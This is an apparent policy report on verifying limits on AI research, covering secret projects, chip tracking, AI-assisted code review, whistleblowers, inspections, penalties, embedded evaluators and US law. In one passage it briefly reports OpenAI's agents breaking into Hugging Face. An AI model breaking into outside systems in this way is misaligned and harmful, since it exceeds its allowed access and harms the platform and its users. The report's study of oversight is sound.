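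According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), it would help most in settling the question to know whether useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. Public data doesn't show this. A verification authority with access to declared organisations' run records could find out by checking the size of the experiments that led to each method the companies adopted. Until then, inspectors would be unwise to assume that a shortage of chips will hold back a hidden project.

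### When AI systems can do the research

As long as a secret project still needs scarce experts, inspectors can look for those experts. The notes to *Article IX* of MIRI's draft treaty cite David Luan, head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a giant computing budget. Inspectors could track a group that size, and probably the tens of thousands of people in Scher's wider estimate.

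Once AI systems can replace those experts, detecting the project will depend largely on where it runs its model. If it used a company's hosted model, its questions would pass through the company's chips, where a classifier could look for prohibited research. Scher writes that this check would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant chips, since running a model takes relatively few. A project with its own copy of the model's weights would not need to send its questions through the company's chips, and Scher doubts that company security could keep weights from a well-resourced state.

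Automation would also reduce the number of people who know about a project and might report it. If each insider had a 2 per cent chance of reporting a project in any year, the chance of at least one report within a year would be 87 per cent with 100 insiders and 10 per cent with five. Real insiders don't act independently, and a secret project would choose loyal ones, so both figures would probably be lower.

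An agreement signed before AI systems can do this work would therefore have better evidence from people. It could also try to preserve that advantage by limiting the development and spread of models capable of AI research, as Scher suggests. A later agreement would depend much more on finding chips and knowing who holds copies of the most capable models.

### Secret methods in large training runs

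Code review can still catch some off-record research when a developer uses the results in a large training run on declared chips. Scher would require developers to submit all the code for training on monitored clusters, perhaps above some size, so that an AI reviewer could look for unfamiliar methods.

The reviewer could find evidence of hidden research without knowing where it took place. If a component of a large run was missing from the catalogue of known methods, the reviewer would search the developer's records for the commits and small runs that led up to it. A new attention mechanism with no such history would be evidence of research elsewhere. The developer might have an innocent explanation, such as a recent paper or a new employee who had learned the method at another company, and inspectors could check either.

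Gundlach's findings make this check more valuable, because the methods with the greatest effect at scale are the ones a violator would most want to use in a large run. But some discoveries would be hard to recognise in such a run. The table groups Barnett's 36 methods by his categories and adds where a reviewer would probably find each kind.

| Category | Number | Where it would show in a large training run |
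|---|---|---|
| Training across many chips | 9 | Code that divides the work between chips |
| Architecture | 8 | The model's code, though one method changes a single number |
| Cheaper operations | 7 | Low-level routines and number formats |
| Training process | 6 | The rule for updating weights and the measure of error |
| Data and tokenisation (splitting text into units) | 4 | Code for splitting text; otherwise only the data |
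| Scaling laws | 2 | Only the chosen size of the model and amount of data |

The last row includes Chinchilla scaling, one of the two changes that mattered most in Gundlach's study. In a training run it would appear as two unusual numbers in a settings file, and a reviewer that looked only for unfamiliar algorithms would not flag it. To catch it, the reviewer would also have to compare the run's overall proportions with known recipes and ask the developer to explain any large difference.

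### When the training is secret too

The check fails if a state does both the research and the training on chips that inspectors don't know about. Training a capable model doesn't take an enormous cluster. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run the size of DeepSeek's R1, about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would take 12 days on 10,000 H100s or about four months on 1,000. Better methods developed in secret would shorten both times.

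Inspectors could not be sure that no hidden cluster existed. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is a very loose upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Inspectors could not fully rule out even a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, though it would be hard to hide.

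Some methods also improve a model without a large training run. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computing. Barnett notes that training after pretraining has generally used much less computing, although companies now spend increasing amounts on reinforcement learning. If the authority reviewed only runs above a high threshold, it might never review such a method.

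A state could also collect secret methods without using them, then leave the agreement with a lead over everyone who had complied. Code review would find nothing before the state left, so inspectors would have to look for the research itself, using evidence from outside the developer's code.

### Evidence from people

Whistleblowers matter most for small projects, because their evidence doesn't depend on cluster size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes this point about development split across relatively small clusters, which inspectors are much less likely to find by looking for buildings. An insider can also explain what the work was for, which is often the hardest thing to learn from records.

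*Article X* in the website version of MIRI's draft treaty protects employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report violations in good faith, along with their families and close associates. It cancels any contract that would stop them from speaking and makes retaliation a treaty violation. States would also have to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe passage.

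The best-documented precedent that Scher cites is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties the commission collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The programme shows that money and anonymity can bring in a lot of evidence against companies. It is weaker evidence about secret government projects, whose staff may face prison or worse and may believe that they are serving their country.

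Interviews could reach people who would not come forward on their own. Under *Article IX*, inspectors could question anyone who used to do restricted research or who now works in a neighbouring field. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors a similar right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. A researcher working on that government's secret project would then have to reveal it in front of an official, so such interviews would be better at exposing secret research by rogue companies than by states.

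Lie detectors would not solve the problem of unrecorded research. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for their staff, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Scher thinks even a weak signal from a test could justify a closer look.

*Article IX* also lets the authority monitor where these researchers work and live. A change of job reveals little by itself. If 3,000 of 30,000 researchers changed jobs in a year and five of them joined a secret project, only one move in 600 would be to that project. Several specialists in the same subject leaving for an obscure employer within a few weeks would be a better lead. The article would also place auditors inside certain organisations, and they could notice a researcher's absence or an unexplained project that never reached the AI reviewer.

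Companies could also have several employees from different divisions sign regular statements that no prohibited research is under way. American law similarly requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. Scher considers the measure cheap but ineffective against a highly competent violator. At a dishonest company, though, several employees would at least have knowingly signed false statements.

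### Intelligence and challenge inspections

Nuclear verification has depended heavily on governments spying on one another. Since the 1970s, arms treaties between Washington and Moscow have authorised "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and forbidden each side to interfere with the other's. *Article X* would require its parties to use such means and would forbid deliberate concealment from them. Scher also lists intercepted communications and financial records, which might show someone renting chips or hiring researchers.

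Such intelligence would probably work less well for AI research. Baker notes that uranium and plutonium are fairly rare and emit radiation, and that obtaining enough weapon-grade material is the hardest step in building a bomb. A nuclear inspector can therefore look for material that every weapons programme needs. Scher points out that AI research has little physical presence apart from chips and data centres, and that it needs relatively few of them.

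An inspection can gather evidence to follow up a tip. Under *Article X*, any party could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and a majority of the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve it. The host country would then have 24 hours to grant access, during which officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The host country and the country that requested the inspection would both have to approve the inspectors, so the authority would keep lists of people acceptable to each state.

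The draft allows at most 20 of these inspections a year in any one country, although the Council could change the number. If a country had 1,000 buildings that might hold a hidden cluster, 20 inspections chosen at random would have a 2 per cent chance of including the right one. Inspectors would have to use them only where they already had a lead. The notice period is also much better suited to inspecting large data centres than to finding a single server.

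The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections at short notice at any facility in any member state, with no right of refusal, but Scher reports that no state has ever requested one. The IAEA has investigated suspected nuclear sites, and Baker found that it did so much more often in countries that had accepted Additional Protocols, stronger agreements that set a much lower political bar for such visits. This suggests that a vote of the Executive Council may be too high a bar. If states often used the power for minor doubts, each inspection would also be less of an accusation.

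Baker found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, which detected the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted. The record would not include violations that nobody discovered, however. These systems replaced weaker ones, and he recommends that states start with an incomplete AI verification system, with legal powers they can expand quickly. For research limits, this would mean settling the rules for interviews and inspections early, even if governments at first rely mainly on code review.

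### Public sources and unexplained gains

Scher expects that people who reject a ban on principle might reveal their violations by publishing results or organising events. The IAEA already collects and analyses scientific papers as part of its checks on nuclear programmes, and an AI system could do this for AI research at much greater scale. This would help little against a careful state, which would not publish, and published papers can be as ambiguous as Iran's papers on modelling.

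Trade and company records may be more useful for finding the chips. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Signals in the Noise* describes its two-year pilot project with the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, which used machine learning to help look for nuclear smuggling in public data. Smugglers use front companies and forged documents, but their transactions still leave traces. The same approach could reveal an unexplained purchase of AI servers, but it would be much less useful for finding machines bought openly before the agreement.

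Testing a finished model can reveal gains that the declared work doesn't explain. The test requires access to the model, so it can't reveal a project that is secret from start to finish, but it could reveal that a declared developer used methods missing from its records. Choosing what to compare the model with is difficult. Gundlach and colleagues show that the algorithms in one sequence of increasingly large models can appear to improve by 63 per cent a year when the models are compared with an LSTM, and not at all when they are compared with an ordinary Transformer. All the models use the same design, and the apparent progress comes entirely from the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM at larger scales.

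The authority could look for undeclared research by using a series of smaller runs to estimate how well the developer's declared methods should perform with the declared computing. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performed as well as the declared methods would with 3 × 10²⁴, the developer would have a threefold gain to explain. That is about a year's progress at the rate before any ban, and would justify interviews and a closer look at the data. A gain of 10 per cent would be within the error of the forecast, so the authority could miss a developer that introduced small improvements one at a time.

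## After a flag: investigation, penalties and safeguards against abuse

When a reviewer flags a commit or an unexplained gain, the verification authority has reason to ask questions but not enough evidence to establish a violation. In the earlier illustration, only about one flag in twelve was correct. Scher proposes that automated reviews escalate to people only when needed, but doesn't set out the steps that follow. The table shows one possible sequence.

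| Step | Who decides to take it | What should be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the developer to explain | The authority's software | A flag that survives a second automated review |
| Request more records | An inspector | A named clause and named files that the explanation doesn't account for |
| Inspect the code and interview staff | A judge or panel independent of the inspectors | Good reason to expect evidence of a breach |
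| Rule that a breach occurred | A panel that took no part in the investigation | Strong evidence, perhaps nine chances in ten |
| Hear an appeal | A separate body with its own engineers | New evidence, a factual error or a misreading of the rule |
| Impose a penalty | The regulator for fines, a criminal court for prison | The ruling; for prison, proof beyond reasonable doubt |

The standard of proof rises because mistakes become more harmful at each step. Let *p* be the probability that a team broke the rule, F the harm of acting against an innocent team and M the harm of letting a guilty one go. Acting does less expected harm than doing nothing when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or

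p > F / (F + M).

If missing a violation is 50 times as bad as making a needless request for records, a 2 per cent chance of a breach is enough to justify the request. A flag with a one-in-twelve chance of being right is well above that threshold. If penalising an innocent developer is nine times as bad as letting a guilty one go, the panel should be at least 90 per cent sure of a breach before it imposes a penalty. The parties would have to negotiate these ratios, and a state that fears human extinction would consider a missed violation much worse than a developer would.

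### From an explanation to a ruling

The developer should answer first, because its answer can often settle the matter in minutes. The reviewer in the earlier example could not tell why a team had used its interpretability tool three times on experimental models. The developer might produce a message in which a safety team asked for those runs. The message would be good evidence if the ledger showed that it existed before the flag, but weak evidence if someone wrote it afterwards.

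If the developer has no notes, the authority could impose a light penalty for poor record-keeping. It should not treat the missing notes as proof of prohibited research, since honest teams also forget to write things down. The authority would still have to prove a breach.

Explanations could remove most of the false cases. In the earlier illustration, a second automated review left 36 cases a week, 16 of them real. Suppose explanations cleared 18 of the 20 false cases, and cover stories cleared two of the real ones. Of the 16 cases left, 14 would be real. A panel that ruled on them without anyone inspecting the code would be wrong in one case in eight.

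A small working example of the middle steps already exists. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about its February 2026 risk report and shared a draft of an internal review. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

The later steps have no such precedent at an AI developer. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could publish its disagreement but had no tribunal to take it to.

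For inspections of private property, Scher suggests search warrants approved by an international judge whom the host country has accepted. He reasons that domestic authorities might be too lenient with their own side, while foreign ones might overreach. The judge would need technical advisers to assess grounds such as "a novel training algorithm."

An appeal would usually concern either the facts or the meaning of the rule. Engineers could settle many factual disputes by repeating the experiment. The Research Controls division would interpret the rule, but it should not hear appeals against its own interpretations. During an appeal, the developer could keep the disputed method out of larger runs, as with other ambiguous projects.

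### Penalties

MIRI's draft treaty leaves penalties largely to each state, which must prohibit and prevent the restricted research. Scher thinks the penalties could plausibly include prison sentences. For companies, a fine deters only if it exceeds the expected gain divided by the chance of having to pay it. If a secret method is worth $200 million, the fine must exceed $400 million when half of all violations end in a fine, and $2 billion when only a tenth do.

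Researchers can work off the record, so the lower chance of detection is quite realistic, and fines would probably need support from other penalties. The authority could bar a violator from large training runs for a year or take some of its chips out of service. Deleting the code would achieve less, because the researchers would still remember the method. Keeping the method out of the next large training run would remove much of its value.

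A public trial could also spread the prohibited method. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of American law, describes this problem in leak cases, where prosecutors may have to reveal more classified information to prove the charge. Officials therefore often prefer administrative penalties. An authority could hold closed hearings and publish the clause that was broken, the penalty and a summary without technical details. But closed hearings are easier to abuse, so the judges and the accused's engineers should see all the evidence.

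### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have begun to admit outsiders who could do some of this investigative work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed on 12 September that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both training processes and finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the step immediately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same that day.

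The case for permanent access grew stronger after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests would also miss violations of a research limit, since evaluators can learn little from a finished model about which experiments led to it.

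On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. It also named the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. SecureBio has a lower tier of access and needs approval to publish.

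OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge because access depends on what each assessment needs. Apollo has a team of six for four months. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

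Evaluators' access to research code is only partly settled. OpenAI's list of available resources includes source code, but its first assessments concern alignment and safeguards. METR, for example, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It is unclear whether evaluators at Anthropic may see model architectures. The CNA report on METR's access describes architecture as off limits, whereas CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes only a right to redact some architectural details from publications. If architecture is off limits, METR could not check a ban on new attention mechanisms.

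In either case, the announced assessments concern safety and risk, not whether an experiment falls under a research limit. Amodei's definition is broad enough for evaluators to check Anthropic's 14-day rule, because the rule is one of the company's commitments. They would mainly need usage logs to do so.

Six people could not do the whole job by hand. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs raises this objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, noting that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. In the earlier illustration, checking one developer's first-stage flags took about eleven people. Embedded evaluators would therefore need an AI reviewer to choose what they read, and they could confirm that the AI had read the right files.

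The evaluators' independence is also in doubt. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025 and that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. A regulator could remove much of the conflict by choosing the evaluators and paying them from a levy on the industry.

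Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about safety and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. This is a strong objection to asking evaluators to certify that a company is safe, but a weaker one to a rule about dates or chip time, which an evaluator can check without measuring that risk.

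### A national regulator and an international body

The same reviewer would work under very different conditions at home and abroad.

| | National regulator checking its own companies | International body checking rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Can compel records and search offices under national law | Has only the access that states have agreed to, perhaps through a sealed data centre |
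| Trust | Developers worry less about foreign theft; rival states have little reason to believe its findings | Rival states can help staff it; developers worry more about theft |
| Penalties | Fines, loss of permits, prison | Adverse findings, sanctions, other states' withdrawal |
| Main blind spot | The government's own projects and favoured companies | Places outside the agreed sites |

A national regulator would be much easier to set up than an international body, and it would be enough for a rule such as Amodei's proposed waiting period. But it would give the Chinese government little assurance about American companies, or the US government about Chinese ones. National regulators could review everything while an international body rechecked a random sample of their verdicts. A regulator that protected its own country's companies would then risk being caught.

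The international body would also have to work quickly. A panel might require 90 per cent certainty of a violation, but a government that thinks its survival is at stake would act on far weaker evidence. If it considered missing a rival's secret project four times as harmful as leaving the agreement over a false alarm, then by the formula above it would leave once the probability of a violation reached 20 per cent. Clearing up false alarms within days could therefore do more to preserve the agreement than punishing violators.

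Amodei's plan follows a similar order. Companies first admit evaluators, then companies in democracies coordinate, and finally democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He acknowledges that the last step raises serious verification problems.

### Legal limits in the United States

An American limit on AI research would have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. According to Mark and Scher, classifying AI research as secret and barring its publication would be a classic prior restraint, an order that forbids speech in advance. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional, and the government has to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

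The government failed that test in 1971, when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. In the *Progressive* case over the hydrogen bomb, a district judge blocked publication, reasoning that free speech could not extend to information capable of ending life itself. The decision does not bind other courts. The government could also point to the bomb's known effects, but Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration for AI in September 2025. Government lawyers could now cite the Hugging Face attack, though Amodei describes its economic damage as minimal.

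A licensing scheme would face an easier test. A court would probably treat it as an administrative prior restraint, which can stand if it has clear standards, prompt decisions, access to judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The same safeguards would be sensible for the escalation steps above even where the Constitution doesn't apply.

It also matters whether a rule restricts sharing a method or using it. In *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about an academic who wanted to publish an encryption program, a district court treated source code as speech. The appeals court declined to extend this to object code, the version written for machines. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights.

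Courts have often upheld controls on what software does, including controls on code for 3D-printed guns. A ban on running a training method would therefore probably be legally safer than a ban on describing it. MIRI's draft treaty would ban both, because it also forbids states from assisting prohibited research through teaching or publication.

Congress would also have to act, because under the major questions doctrine an agency needs clear authorisation from it to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in 2022 to strike down a climate rule for power plants. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the power to license frontier AI or classify research on it. They also consider the Defense Production Act too weak a basis, because it is meant to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict technology.

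Even a new agency might move too slowly. A significant rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days in public comment and another 90 days in final review, a total of 210 to 240 days, not counting drafting. If the computing needed for a given AI ability falls threefold a year, it would roughly halve in that time. Congress could shorten the process. Rules that concern foreign affairs are already exempt from public comment, and that exemption might cover rules that implement a treaty.

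### Objections about abuse and cost

Scher warns that governments could misuse verification for political repression and excessive surveillance. Some of the mechanisms he lists are very intrusive, such as monitoring software on researchers' work devices and secure workplaces that ban personal phones. Reviewing code is less intrusive because it concerns the work more than the person. But a review that also covered chat messages would expose illnesses, job searches and complaints about managers, and might even identify a whistleblower.

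The agreement could limit the reviewer to code, run records and project documents unless a judge approved access to more. It could also forbid using the findings for any purpose outside the agreement, and let whistleblowers report through a channel that neither the developer nor the reviewer can read. These protections would work reasonably well only where courts are independent.

**Political misuse.** False flags would make selective punishment easy. If an honest developer received 200 false flags a week, a hostile official would have more than 10,000 pretexts a year to investigate it. To limit this, the authority could choose some cases at random, have an outside judge approve every inspection, and publish the number of flags and inspections for each company. If one company had a fifth of the flags and four-fifths of the inspections, it could use those figures to challenge the inspections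 in court. Precise rules would also help by leaving officials less to interpret.

**Theft of secrets.** Inspectors are attractive targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, including an unsuccessful attempt to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A national intelligence service would be far more capable than these attackers.

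A list of flags would be especially valuable because it would identify a developer's newest methods. This is another reason to leave the detailed findings with the developer. But secrecy can make an assessment harder to check. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the company's redactions to METR's October assessment had this effect, though he defended them, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

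Compliance could entrench large companies, because some of the work, such as keeping a ledger and making runs repeatable, is nearly the same for a company of any size. If it took five engineers, it would occupy a quarter of the staff at a company of 20 but only 0.25% at a company of 2,000. A government could supply free software or exempt small developers, but a wide exemption would also exempt the small clusters where people can discover many new methods.

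If the catalogue treats existing methods as permitted, it also favours the leading companies, which can keep using their secret methods while a newcomer may not invent equivalents. Forcing the leaders to share would spread the knowledge that the agreement is meant to contain. Amodei presents pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage, but a smaller rival would object to the leaders keeping that advantage. A tax on the leaders' extra profits might make the arrangement fairer, but it wouldn't help the newcomer compete.

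**Harm to permitted research.** A wrongly flagged team loses time, and other teams may avoid the subject. The authority could pay compensation when it wrongly stops a project. If stopping a team of five cost $20,000 a day, the authority would owe $480,000 for a mistaken 24-day stop, which would encourage it to use accurate reviewers and decide quickly.

### Governments and companies that reject limits

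Some opponents reject the limits themselves, however well an authority enforces them. President Trump opposes "globalist regulation" of AI, and ETV Bharat reports that his administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. The voluntary White House accord that leading developers signed in September follows that approach. Anthropic describes its pledge as a partnership with independent external auditors or evaluators. An administration with these views could accept evaluators the companies invite but still refuse foreign inspectors. China has promised cooperation on AI but has not announced any limit on research.

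Amodei supports slowing AI development but opposes halting it. He argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He also thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers of later models from the weak models of the time. He now believes an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.
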